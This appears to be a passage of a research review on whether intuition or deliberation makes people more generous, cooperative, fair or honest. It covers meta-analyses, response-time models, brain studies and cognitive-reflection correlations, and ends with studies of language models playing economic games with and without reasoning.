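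A 2020 meta-analysis pooled 60 experiments with 12,574 people in 12 countries. The experiments measured giving in dictator games or to charity, and promoted intuition with time limits, memory tasks, tiring tasks or prompts. Promoting intuition changed giving by −0.015 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.070 to 0.041). With a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, that is a drop of 0.4 points, with an interval from a drop of about 1.8 to a rise of about 1. None of the four techniques had a significant effect by itself.

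The researchers could analyze women and men separately in 50 of the experiments, which included 10,728 people. The effects below are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks statistical significance.

| Experiments | Effect of intuition on women | Effect of intuition on men |
|---|---|---|
| Rand and colleagues' experiments, except four that deceived participants | 0.135* | −0.078 |
| Experiments that Rand and colleagues did not have | −0.070 | −0.066 |
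| All 50 | −0.008 | −0.079* |

The first row reproduces the 2016 finding, so leaving out the four deceptive experiments did not change the result. The result changed because of the 32 added experiments, in which intuition had the same slightly negative effect on women as on men. The estimate for men was nearly the same in the two sets and became significant mainly because there were more data.

In the bottom row, the effect on men is significant and the effect on women is not, but the difference between them could be due to chance. The effect on men is also only about two percentage points. These results don't justify replacing the old claim with a new one, that intuition makes men selfish and doesn't affect women.

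Some of the added experiments differed from the earlier ones. Rand and colleagues had excluded tiring tasks and used only games with a single anonymous recipient. But the larger analysis found no sign that effects depended on the technique or on whether a charity received the money. A more likely explanation is that the women's result was partly luck. Researchers who find no overall effect can divide the participants by sex, income, trust or culture, and each division is another chance to find a pattern by luck. Such a pattern needs testing on new data, and the gender difference did not hold up when tested this way.

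### Whether opposite effects cancel out

As with cooperation, an average near zero might hide opposite effects on different people. If intuition never had any effect, about three of the 60 experiments should have produced significant results by chance, but 13 did. Eight of those found less giving under intuition and five found more. Either the effect varies, or researchers were more likely to report significant results.

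The 2020 analysis tested possible explanations for the variation. The stakes, the country and the type of participant made no detectable difference, but the wording of the game may have. In eight experiments, the money started out with the recipient, and the dictator decided how much to take. Intuition seemed to favor the recipient more in these games than in the usual version, although the difference was significant only when the analysis also compared results across studies. If the difference is real, hurried people may be inclined to leave money where it is, which looks generous when the recipient starts with the money and selfish when the dictator does.

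Merkel and Lohse (2018), in *Is fairness intuitive?*, accounted for how much more a person likes one option than the other. They still found that time pressure did not consistently promote fairness in two-option dictator games or in prisoner's dilemmas.

The researchers who ran the 2020 analysis also designed an experiment that should work whether a person's intuition is generous or selfish. If deliberation conflicts with that intuition, resolving the conflict should take self-control in either case. They had 198 students act as dictators in 16 games. For half of them, the option that paid the dictator more always paid the recipient less, while for the other half, one option was best for both. All the dictators then spent five minutes naming the ink color of words that spelled other colors.

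The dictators who had faced real tradeoffs found their choices harder and more uncomfortable than the other dictators did, but they did almost as well on the color task. They averaged 146 correct answers, compared with 149 for the others. The difference, 0.19 standard deviations, was not significant.

This is weak evidence against a conflict between intuition and deliberation, because it depends on ego depletion, which the large multi-laboratory tests found to be very small at most. An experiment with 99 dictators in each group could also reliably detect only effects of at least 0.40 standard deviations. The students' discomfort may be better evidence, because it suggests that they felt torn between their own interest and the recipient's, though that conflict may not be between intuition and deliberation.

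## Response times, first answers and brain measurements

A player in a dictator game who feels torn between her own interest and someone else's should take longer to choose. Researchers can look for signs of this conflict by timing people who decide at their own pace, asking for a quick answer and then a considered one, or scanning people's brains. Each method gives evidence about how people reach a decision, but that evidence is easy to overinterpret.

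### Why a fast choice need not be intuitive

Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) found that people who decided faster cooperated more, which seemed to show that cooperation is intuitive. The reasoning is that intuition is fast, so a fast choice probably came from intuition. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, object to inferring the cause of a choice from its speed, because other things also make choices fast. The most important is how strongly the person prefers one option. Someone choosing between $50 and $5 will decide quickly even if she deliberates.

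Changing only the payoffs of a game can therefore reverse which choice is faster. In a four-player public goods game where each unit contributed pays *r* to every player, the giver loses 1 − *r* per unit and the other three gain 3*r* in total. Suppose a selfish player cares only about his own earnings, while a generous player values a unit for someone else at 0.9 of a unit for herself. The last two columns show how much better each player finds their preferred option, per unit contributed.

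| Return to each player (*r*) | Cost to the giver | Gain to the other three | Selfish player | Generous player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Keeps, by 0.70 | Gives, by 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Keeps, by 0.50 | Gives, by 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.7 | Keeps, by 0.10 | Gives, by 2.33 |

Neither player changes their choice. But when the return is 0.3, keeping is an easy decision for him and giving is a hard one for her, so the selfish choice is faster. When the return is 0.9, the generous choice is faster. A researcher who inferred intuition from speed would conclude that people are intuitively selfish in the first game and intuitively generous in the last.

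Krajbich and colleagues ran this experiment with students in Zurich, who each made one decision at each return. The researchers compared the faster and slower halves of the 175 students who understood the rules.

| Return to each player | Average contribution | Faster half | Slower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

The differences in the top and bottom rows were statistically significant and in opposite directions. The middle row has the same payoffs as the 2012 experiments, but here the faster students gave somewhat less, a difference that was not significant. Krajbich and colleagues explain this by noting that their students gave slightly less than half of their money on average, while the 2012 participants gave slightly more than half. That explanation fits the theory, but in the middle row, both the difference between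 fast and slow students and the difference between their 47 percent average and 50 percent could be due to chance.

They found a similar pattern among 25 people who each made 70 choices as dictators. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1. They then used each person's choices to estimate how much that person valued the other's money. When they compared decisions in which the preferred option was better by the same amount, selfish and generous choices took about equally long. Selfish choices had looked faster because the games included more cases in which these people clearly preferred to keep the money. With only 25 people, there could still be a small difference in speed, but the raw response times are no longer evidence of one.

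### Conflict and individual differences

Rand came to accept that response times mostly reflect something other than intuition. In *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015) found that people who gave everything or nothing decided faster than people who gave an amount in between. They attributed the slower decisions to conflict between self-interest and the wish to cooperate. When they made people feel more conflicted, decisions took longer and more people chose intermediate amounts.

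Whether cooperators are faster on average then depends on who takes part. Evans and Rand point out that most fast decisions will be generous if most people with firm preferences want to give everything, and selfish if most of them want to keep everything. In two of the 2015 studies, promoting intuition raised cooperation but did not change how conflicted people felt or how extreme their choices were. Rand could therefore drop the argument from response times and still defend the social heuristics hypothesis with experiments that manipulate intuition.

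The conflict explanation also predicts that speed will depend on a person's social value orientation, a measure of how much weight they usually give to other people's payoffs. Andrighetto, Capraro and colleagues tested this in *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*, a meta-analysis of eight studies with 5,232 people. Faster decisions were more cooperative among prosocial people and less cooperative among individualists, who mainly consider their own payoffs. The extremity of people's choices accounted for part of the relationship. This is good evidence that people decide quickly when they do what they generally prefer, but it doesn't show whether they acquired the preference as a habit or by thinking about it long ago.

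In the repeated games of *Social Environment Shapes the Speed of Cooperation*, people cooperated faster than they defected when the other players were cooperative, and defected faster when the others were not. Cooperation was also faster when people knew nothing about their partners. This could be because people bring a cooperative habit to the laboratory, or because they expect strangers to cooperate and feel little conflict about doing the same.

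Some differences in response time may come from how much participants read. *Neuronal correlates of social decision making are influenced by social value orientation*, a brain-imaging study, found that selfish participants responded faster than prosocial ones, and inferred that the selfish participants automatically chose the higher payoff for themselves. But it also notes that prosocial participants considered the receiver's payoff in every decision, and reading more numbers takes longer even for someone with no selfish impulse to overcome.

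*The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* reports the objection that the faster of two groups may still have taken long enough to deliberate. It advises against drawing firm conclusions yet about how response times relate to generosity.

### Evidence-accumulation models

The link between strong preferences and quick choices is a central prediction of evidence-accumulation models, which psychologists first developed for memory and perception. In these models, a dictator deciding whether to keep some money or share it considers the options in many small steps. At one step she may think of what she could buy, and at the next of the other person's disappointment. Each thought moves a running total toward "keep" or "share", and she chooses when the total reaches a threshold on either side.

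The drift is the average movement per step in the running total of evidence. If a person strongly prefers one option, the drift is large and the total soon reaches that option's threshold, so they decide quickly. The total may also start closer to one threshold, which is called a starting bias, and they then need less evidence to choose that option. Time pressure brings the thresholds closer together, so they decide after fewer steps and with less evidence.

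A simplified example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose each step has a 52 percent chance of moving toward "keep" and a 48 percent chance of moving toward "share". Each threshold is four steps from the middle without time pressure and two steps with it. The table gives the probability that she keeps the money.

| Starting point | Without time pressure | With time pressure |
|---|---|---|
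| In the middle | 58% | 54% |
| One step closer to "keep" | 70% | 78% |

If she starts in the middle, hurrying makes her choice more random, because the slight drift has less time to affect it. If she starts closer to "keep", hurrying makes her more likely to keep the money, because that threshold is then only one step away. Likewise, hurrying makes someone who starts closer to "share" more likely to share.

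Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, tested this with 102 people who each made 200 choices as dictators. In one game, a dictator could take 95 points and leave the receiver 18, or take 85 and leave 21. People had two seconds for each choice in one block of games, had to wait ten seconds before choosing in another, and could take as long as they liked in the rest.

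Chen and Krajbich sorted people by the choices they made with unlimited time. Under time pressure, generous people became more generous and selfish people became more selfish. After a delay, selfish people became less selfish, but the drop in generosity among generous people was not significant. The results under time pressure are more convincing. Anyone who looks unusually selfish in one set of choices will tend to look less so in the next, even if a delay has no effect, but this tendency can't explain why people became more extreme under time pressure.

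The researchers also estimated each person's starting point from the untimed choices alone, and it was on the predicted side for 70 of the 102 people. People who were more selfish under time pressure than after a delay mostly started closer to the selfish option, and the others mostly started closer to the generous one.

These models offer an alternative to the idea of two systems. In them, hurried people use the same process as everyone else but stop earlier, so their starting bias counts for more. The strength of people's preference still had a clear effect on their speed under the two-second limit. It should have had little effect if they had switched to an automatic process that ignores the details of each choice. However, someone could reasonably call the starting bias intuition and the accumulation of evidence deliberation, and Chen and Krajbich present their model as a way to reconcile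 the two views.

The model conflicts with the claim that everyone's intuition points the same way. Under time pressure, 56 people were more selfish than they were after a delay, and 46 were more generous. Women were no more likely than men to become more generous under time pressure, contrary to the earlier claim that giving is intuitive for women.

We don't know where the starting biases came from. Chen and Krajbich suggest that people who keep making the same kind of choice may shift their starting point to save time, and this could have happened during the 200 games. In a game played only once, a bias would have to come from earlier experience, as the social heuristics hypothesis proposes, or from something like the wording of the instructions. The delay results are harder to interpret because many people had probably decided well before the ten seconds were up.

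Time pressure has also had unreliable average effects on giving in this kind of experiment. In the first study of *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, people made the generous choice 36.5 percent of the time under high time pressure and 41.1 percent under low time pressure. Neither of two replications found this difference.

### First answers and second thoughts

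A more direct way to test whether deliberation changes people's choices is to record their choices before and after it. Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys (2021) did this in *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*, which reports seven studies with about 750 people. Participants first memorized a pattern of marks on a grid. While remembering it, they had between two and six seconds, depending on the study, to give the first answer that came to mind. They then saw the same choice again and could reconsider without a memory task. In four of the studies, they had to wait at least ten seconds before giving their final answer.

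The table combines the counts from the separate studies. In the ultimatum game, participants were responders, and the researchers counted rejecting an unfair offer as prosocial, although some people may reject out of spite.

| Game | Same answer twice | Selfish, then prosocial | Prosocial, then selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 84.4% | 9.6% | 6.1% |
| Ultimatum game | 85.5% | 8.4% | 6.1% |
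| Public goods game | 78.5% | 7.7% | 13.8% |
| All games | 83.1% | 8.8% | 8.1% |

Only 15 percent of final selfish answers had started out as prosocial ones, and only 19 percent of final prosocial answers had started out as selfish. If either kind of answer required deliberation, most answers of that kind would have started out as the other. People therefore don't usually need time to overcome either a generous impulse or a selfish one. This is strong evidence against the assumption that De Neys calls exclusivity.

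The evidence against the claim that deliberation shifts behavior somewhat in one direction is weaker. In both public goods studies, more people switched to keeping their money than to contributing it, a net change of about six percentage points. Bago and colleagues acknowledge that the social heuristics hypothesis predicts this direction. The effect is larger than the one or two points in the pooled cooperation experiments, perhaps because both the deadline and the memory task restricted the first answer. But each participant made several similar choices, so the estimate is less certain than it would be with the same number of independent choices. In the ultimatum game, more people switched to accepting offers in one study, but more switched to rejecting them in the other.

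The results also help explain why experiments on deliberation find such small average effects. Even a technique that completely prevented deliberation could affect only the minority who would otherwise have changed their answer, and their changes mostly cancel out. Across all the games, the net change toward prosocial choices was 0.7 percentage points.

People who have just given an answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make deliberation look less important than it is. Bago and colleagues checked for this by having other people answer only once, with no deadline, and found that average choices differed by no more than about seven points. This check can't rule out the effect, because the averages would stay the same if the wish to be consistent stopped equal numbers of people from switching in each direction.

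The method may also overstate the importance of deliberation. When one option was both fairer and more profitable, people still chose the other in about 13 percent of first answers, so some may have been guessing or misreading. Some of the switches were probably corrections of these mistakes. A fuller test would include a group that answered twice under the same restrictions, to show how often people switch without a chance to deliberate.

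In the studies that asked about difficulty, people who later changed their answer had found the first decision harder. This agrees with the research on response times. Reflection seems to affect people most when they find the options nearly equal, while people with a clear preference usually make the same choice with or without it.

### Brain activity in honest people and cheaters

In *Patterns of neural activity associated with honest and dishonest moral decisions*, Greene and Paxton (2009) used brain imaging to test whether honesty takes self-control (the Will theory) or comes naturally (the Grace theory). Participants predicted coin flips and won money for correct predictions. In some rounds they recorded their prediction beforehand, and in others they only said afterward whether they had been right, so they could cheat. The researchers identified likely cheaters by their improbably high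 success rates.

Honest people showed no extra activity in brain regions associated with control when they passed up a chance to cheat. Cheaters showed extra activity there both when they cheated and when they refrained. The result for honest people fits Grace theory, but the result for cheaters suggests that Will theory may be right about people who are tempted, since they seem to exert control when they behave honestly.

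Speer, Smidts and Boksem reached a related conclusion in *Cognitive control increases honesty in cheaters but cheating in those who are honest* (2020). They paid people for saying they had found three differences between two pictures, although some pairs had fewer than three. Because the researchers knew which pairs these were, they could identify individual lies, which Greene and Paxton could not. Activity in brain regions associated with control correlated with honesty among people who mostly cheated, and with cheating among people who were mostly honest. On this view, control helps people depart from their usual behavior, whether that makes them more or less honest.

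That would fit the different starting biases in Chen and Krajbich's model, but the evidence depends on another kind of reverse inference, from activity in a brain region to a mental process. *When fixing problems kills personal development* gives the example of the anterior cingulate cortex, where many researchers took activity as a sign of mental conflict until others showed that physical or mental effort could activate the same region without conflict. The paper adds that rejecting all such inferences would be too pessimistic. A region that is active during few other processes, for instance, would be a better guide. But extra activity in a cheater's prefrontal cortex could mean that he is resisting temptation, working out whether he can get away with a lie, or just finding the decision difficult.

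The scans also cannot show that cognitive control caused anyone to lie or tell the truth. The researchers did not assign people to be honest or dishonest, and people who cheat may differ in many other ways, including how much they want the money. The brain activity might also result from feeling torn, without influencing the choice.

### Stimulating the prefrontal cortex

Knoch, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2006) came closer to testing a cause in *Diminishing reciprocal fairness by disrupting the right prefrontal cortex*. They used magnetic pulses to disrupt activity in a region at the side of the prefrontal cortex that researchers often associate with self-control, then had people respond to offers in the ultimatum game. People rejected fewer unfair offers after stimulation on the right side, but not on the left. They still judged the offers very unfair.

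Knoch and colleagues concluded that people need this region to resist the money and act on their sense of fairness. This supports the self-control account and conflicts with the view that rejection is automatic and acceptance takes thought. It also means that people's conduct can change without their moral opinions changing.

Because the researchers controlled the stimulation, the experiment is much better evidence of cause than a brain scan. It shows that the region influences rejection, but the region may do more than support deliberation. In Bago and colleagues' ultimatum games, people who ultimately rejected an offer had already rejected it in their first answer 84 percent of the time, within three seconds and under a memory load. If the right prefrontal cortex also contributes to those quick rejections, disrupting it could make people accept unfair offers without reducing how much they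 deliberate.

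## Cognitive reflection scores as predictors of behavior

Brain stimulation, time limits and memory tasks interfere with how people think during a decision. Some researchers instead measure how readily each person reflects, usually with the Cognitive Reflection Test, and examine whether more reflective people treat others differently.

### What the test measures

Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, introduced the test as a measure of people's ability or inclination to think about a question and resist the first answer that comes to mind. Its best-known item is the bat-and-ball problem that Isler and Yilmaz used, here in dollars ($1.10 together, with the bat costing $1 more). In a passage quoted in Drossbucket's *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018), Kahneman and Frederick explain that 10 cents is tempting because $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents.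 Anyone who checks this answer will see that it is wrong, since the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, then

*x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10, so *x* = 0.05,

and the ball costs 5 cents. The original test has three such items, and longer versions have seven or 17.

A high score depends on numerical skill and prior exposure as well as a willingness to check. Someone may suspect that 10 cents is wrong but be unable to set up the equation, and someone good at algebra may see the right answer at once. Capraro, Corgnet and colleagues (2017), in *Deliberation favours social efficiency by making people disregard their relative shares*, found a correlation of 0.60 between reflection scores and a test of numerical skill among 192 people. A person who has seen the bat-and-ball problem before can also remember the answer. Capraro and colleagues changed the stories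 and numbers so that their online participants couldn't look the answers up. Without such changes, people who take part in many studies may score higher just because they know the items, and these people also have the most experience with economic games.

### Giving and fairness

In *The cognitive basis of social behavior* (Corgnet, Espín and Hernán-González, 2015), 150 students in the United States and 158 in Spain chose between an even split of money with a stranger and several uneven ones. The even split gave each person $2 in the United States and €10 in Spain. The students later took a seven-item reflection test. The table shows how many percentage points the share of students choosing the uneven option changed with each additional correct answer. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 percent level.

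| What the uneven option does | United States | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Takes money from the other person, with no gain to the chooser | −2.9* | −3.1 |
| Gives the other person more, at no cost to the chooser | +8.3* | +4.7 |
| Gives both people more, but the other person most | +7.3* | +4.9* |
| Moves money from the other person to the chooser | −1.6 | +4.0 |
| Gives the chooser €2 more and the other person €6 less | | +4.2 |
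| Costs the chooser €2 and gives the other person €6 more | | −1.1 |

More reflective students were less likely to take money away from someone when they gained nothing by it. In the American sample, the predicted share who did so fell from roughly 24 percent among those with no correct answers to 4 percent among those with seven. More reflective students were also more willing to let the other person end up with more money than they did. But in the last three rows, where generosity costs the chooser money, reflection was not significantly related to the choice, and for the one choice that both samples faced, the two estimates had opposite signs.

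A student who refuses to let a stranger have $4 while she gets $2 may be spiteful, or she may dislike inequality. Corgnet and colleagues distinguished the two by looking at each person's whole set of choices, and found that both patterns were more common among less reflective students. These results don't simply mean that reflective people are nicer, because someone who values equality for its own sake might not regard the reflective students' choices as an improvement.

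Less reflective students may also have been more careless. In Spain, 22 students made choices that no single set of preferences could explain. Corgnet and colleagues excluded them, and the change in group sizes shows that 17 came from the 85 students with lower scores and five from the 73 with higher scores. Guessing pulls the share choosing either option toward 50 percent, and the lower scorers in Spain were closer to 50 percent than the higher scorers on all six choices. But guessing can't be the whole explanation. About 68 percent of the higher scorers let the other person have more at no cost to themselves, compared with 48 percent of the lower scorers. Guessing alone would produce a share that low only if nearly all the lower scorers had guessed, and their other choices show that most of them didn't.

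General intelligence did not account for the pattern either. In the American sample, reflection scores correlated at 0.43 with scores on Raven's matrices, a test of completing abstract patterns. When Corgnet and colleagues included both scores in the same analysis, the reflection score predicted the choices about as well as before, but the Raven score no longer predicted them.

*Social Preferences and Cognitive Reflection* (Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara, 2015) found something similar in dictator games. Impulsive dictators, who had given the tempting wrong answer at least twice, were strongly averse to inequality. Reflective dictators generally cared less about how the money was distributed, but they gave significantly more when giving cost them nothing. Other measures of ability can give different results. The paper cites a 2013 study by Chen and colleagues in which students with higher math scores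 on the SAT, an American college admissions test, were more generous as dictators.

### Rejecting unfair offers

In *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, Calvillo and Burgeno tested whether reflection predicts how people respond in the ultimatum game. In their first study, 184 students saw an offer of $2 out of $10, and 54 percent accepted. Those who accepted had answered an average of 1.16 of seven reflection items correctly, compared with 0.76 for those who rejected the offer. The correlation between reflection score and acceptance was 0.15. In the second study, 306 students took a 17-item test and each responded to 20 offers. Their scores had a correlation of 0.14 with the share of offers they accepted. Reflection accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in both studies. The longer test was considerably more reliable, so measurement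 error in the short one probably doesn't explain the weak relationship.

The direction matches the experiments in which hurried responders rejected more offers and delayed responders accepted more. But if reflective people accept offers because they control their anger, their scores should matter most for insulting offers. Calvillo and Burgeno found no significant sign of this. Students with high scores tended to accept more offers of every size, including even splits, which give nobody a reason to be angry. Perhaps they understood better that rejecting an offer leaves the responder with nothing.

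Another possible explanation is that some people who reject low offers just dislike having less than someone else. In one choice in Corgnet and colleagues' study, students could take an option that paid them $3 and another person $5, or one that paid both $2. Only 58 percent of the American students with lower cognitive reflection scores took the first option, compared with more than 80 percent of those with higher scores. Nobody had made these students an unfair offer, so they had no proposer to punish.

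### Cheating

The evidence on honesty is more dramatic but less consistent. Ruffle and Tobol (2016), in *Clever Enough to Tell the Truth*, had 427 Israeli soldiers roll a die in private and gave them half an hour of early leave for each point they reported. Soldiers whose military entrance scores qualified them for officer training reported an average of 3.5, the average expected from honest reports, while the others reported 4.21. This is weak evidence about reflection in particular, because the entrance score also depends on schooling and, for men, on an interview partly designed to assess honesty.

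Ruffle and Tobol therefore repeated the experiment with 156 civilians at a shopping mall in Jerusalem. Participants earned ten shekels per point and also took the three-item reflection test.

| Correct answers | Share who reported a six |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.5% |
| 1 | 18.4% |
| 2 | 17.5% |
| 3 | 7.7% |

If everyone reported honestly, about 16.7 percent would report a six. Nearly all the sixes above that rate came from people who got every item wrong, so honesty may not rise steadily with reflection. The percentages match 17 of 41 people in the first row and two of 26 in the last. With so few people, the 7.7 percent in the last row could come from honest reporting, without the best reasoners hiding any sixes.

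Cheaters don't always report a six, so the number of sixes may understate how much the better reasoners cheated. Among people with the two highest Raven scores, between 37 and 42 percent reported a one, two or three, compared with the roughly half expected if everyone were honest.

Ruffle and Tobol also cite two studies with different results. Gino and Ariely (2012) found no significant relationship between reflection scores and dishonesty, and Fosgaard and colleagues (2013) found that people with higher scores were more likely to cheat. Something related to the civilians' scores, such as how much they needed the money, could also explain their results. The large replications of the die-roll experiment found no clear effect of time pressure on cheating. They should have found more cheating under time pressure if the civilians with low scores cheated because they failed to stop and think.

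### Cooperation and learned habits

Reflection scores are hard to interpret in one-shot cooperation games because a player who can't solve the test's bat-and-ball problem may also misunderstand the payoffs. Even among players who understand the rules, the findings on giving don't clearly predict whether more reflective players will cooperate more or less. Capraro and colleagues point out that a reflective player should contribute if she wants to raise the group's total earnings, but not if she wants to raise her own.

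The social heuristics hypothesis predicts, more specifically, that the relationship depends on the habits people have learned. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) tested this by creating habits in the laboratory. Their 96 participants first played many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In some sessions, each round had a seven-in-eight chance of being followed by another with the same partner, so cooperation could be profitable. In the others, the chance was one in eight, and exploiting a cooperator was more profitable. Everyone then played one-shot games with real money, including a public goods game and a dictator game.

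People from the cooperative sessions were more generous in the one-shot games. Peysakhovich and Rand gave the other group a larger starting sum to offset its lower earnings, so the difference was not simply due to wealth. In a further experiment, the effect also appeared when the recipients were strangers who had not taken part in the earlier rounds, so people weren't just repaying those who had treated them well.

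The earlier rounds had much less influence on people with high reflection scores, as the hypothesis predicts. The correlation between reflection and giving can therefore depend on which rounds people played first. Suppose that less reflective people give 50 percent after the cooperative rounds and 20 percent after the others, while reflective people give 20 percent either way. A researcher who studied only people who had played the cooperative rounds would conclude that reflection makes people selfish, while one who studied only those who had played the other rounds would find no relationship. Studies in places with different everyday habits could disagree for the same reason.

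The evidence for this is limited. Peysakhovich and Rand assigned whole sessions to one environment or the other, and this experiment had only six sessions. Dividing its 96 participants by both environment and reflection score also leaves small groups. A second experiment, with 122 people in ten sessions, found the same pattern in how willing people were to pay to punish others.

The early rounds also show why thinking ahead can favor cooperation in a repeated game. In the cooperative sessions, two cooperators earned 4 points each per round, a defector earned 5 against a cooperator, and two defectors earned 1 each. Suppose a player's partner cooperates first and then copies whatever she did in the previous round. A game lasts eight rounds on average, so over a typical game she earns

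- 4 × 8 = 32 points if she always cooperates, and
- 5 + 1 × 7 = 12 points if she always defects.

A player who considers only the current round sees that defecting earns one more point but overlooks that it loses her 20 points over the whole game.

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) found this advantage of higher ability in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. They put people with higher and lower intelligence scores in separate groups and had each group play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In the long run, the higher-scoring groups cooperated much more, especially when players had to weigh an immediate gain against a later loss. This fits the distinction between pure and strategic cooperation, but it doesn't show that more intelligent people are more willing to make a sacrifice for someone they will never meet again.

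### Why a correlation cannot replace an experiment

People with high reflection scores differ from others in ways unrelated to how long they think about a choice, possibly including education and childhood circumstances. In both of Corgnet and colleagues' samples, men scored higher than women, so a sex difference in generosity could look like an effect of reflection unless researchers adjust for sex. A high score on puzzles also doesn't show that someone deliberated in a game. A woman who solves all seven items may share her money within two seconds because she decided years ago to be generous.

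Capraro and colleagues used both reflection scores and time rules in the same study. Participants in the United States and India faced the same six kinds of choice as the Spanish students. One group had no time rule, another had to make each choice within five seconds, and a third had to wait at least 15 seconds before choosing. The researchers related reflection scores to choices among the 192 people without a time rule, and compared the choices of the other two groups, which had 316 people in total.

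Both methods linked deliberation to choices that raise the total amount of money. They also mostly linked it to less concern for relative shares, whether out of egalitarianism or spite, although time delay had a significant effect on only one of the two measures of each motive. More reflective people were somewhat more likely to choose whatever paid them most (*p* = 0.07), but waiting had no such effect (*p* = 0.83). Waiting did seem to have this effect among the 100 participants who had never taken part in similar studies (*p* = 0.06), so the two methods may not conflict.

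The agreement is encouraging because the methods have different weaknesses. Education could explain the correlation with reflection scores but not the effect of a randomly assigned delay, and late answers could affect only the timed comparison. But the timed comparison was not fully random. Capraro and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a comprehension question asked after the choices, and hurried people may have failed more often. Their main analysis also left out people who broke the time rule, although including them gave similar results.

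Reflection scores predicted choices less well in the groups with time rules, particularly under time pressure. We would expect this if reflective people choose differently partly because they think during the task, since a five-second limit gives them little chance to do so. If they differed only in their values or upbringing, the limit should have mattered less. However, these groups took the reflection test after the timed choices, which may have affected their scores. A stronger test would use debiasing training to make randomly chosen people more reflective, then check whether their choices became more like those of people who already score high.

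## Language models in economic games, with and without reasoning

A person can play a one-shot game for the first time only once, so experimenters have to compare different people or ask the same person again. A language model can play the same game hundreds of times with no memory of earlier rounds, and researchers can sometimes switch its reasoning on and off. Most studies, however, compare a reasoning model, trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, with a different model that lacks this training. Any difference between the two could come from the reasoning or from the training.

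### Li and Shirado's experiments

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) based their first game on the 2012 experiments by Rand, Greene and Nowak. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has no built-in reasoning stage, played the same four-player public goods game, in which the pot is doubled, except that it had to either keep all 100 of its points or contribute them all.

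GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of 100 trials when it answered directly. When the researchers made it write a fixed number of reasoning steps first, its cooperation rate was sharply lower with five or six steps and was 33 percent with 15. In another test, they showed the model its first answer and told it to reflect, consider the outcomes and respond again, which reduced its cooperation rate by 57.7 percent.

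The instructions may have caused these drops. Training can't explain them, because the model stayed the same. Telling a model to consider the outcomes directs it to the payoffs, much as "use your brain" may have hinted to people that they should look after their own money. In one five-step trial, GPT-4o started by clarifying the objective and finished by considering uncertainty and ensuring self-interest, although the prompt had not asked it to serve its own interest.

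Li and Shirado then compared models from four developers with and without reasoning, again with 100 trials per game. Each cell gives the result without reasoning, then with it.

| Models | Dictator game, share given | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation | Public goods game, cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
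| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every comparison, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still cooperated almost every time with reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning, although it gave away half its points in the dictator game. "Greed" is a strong word for the dictator game results, since three of the four models with reasoning gave close to the 30 percent that people typically give.

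Some of the drop in the other two games may reflect how the options were presented rather than a change in generosity. The cooperative choice was always labeled Option A and listed first. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A at least 96 percent of the time in all four games that offered two options, including two in which Option A meant punishing someone. A model that answers directly may favor the first option, and reasoning could remove that tendency. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o chose Option A only 13 percent of the time in one punishment game, and giving also fell in the dictator game, where the models named a number instead of choosing an option.

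The punishment results were mixed. When a partner had failed to share, a model could pay 6 points to take away 30 of the partner's. GPT-4o did so in 13 percent of trials and o1 in 4 percent. When the model was a bystander who had seen one player take from another, GPT-4o punished in 98 percent of trials and o1 in 59 percent. The Gemini models showed the same pattern. But DeepSeek-R1 punished more often than DeepSeek-V3 as a bystander (100 percent compared with 95) and less often when its own partner had failed to share (79 percent compared with 90). Its minimum acceptable offer in the ultimatum game was also higher, at 22 points out of 100 compared with 10. Turning on thinking shifted Claude's results in the same directions as DeepSeek's.

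Li and Shirado also had groups of four models play the public goods game for ten rounds, without telling them how many there would be. Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average and groups of o1 earned 740. These totals seem to count only the points that contributions added, since four players who always contribute would add 4,000. Adding the 100 points each player received every round would bring the totals to about 7,900 and 4,700. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding. As the rounds went on, GPT-4o contributed less and o1 somewhat more. Groups with two of each model started at 57.5 percent cooperation and ended below 50 percent.

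### Separating reasoning from training

Li and Shirado assume that models from the same developer share training data and methods. But o1 had extra training in solving problems, which may have taught it to treat a game as a problem with a correct answer. It might then defect even without reasoning first. Only the tests that added reasoning steps to GPT-4o and switched on thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet compare a model with itself. One found a very large effect and the other a small one.

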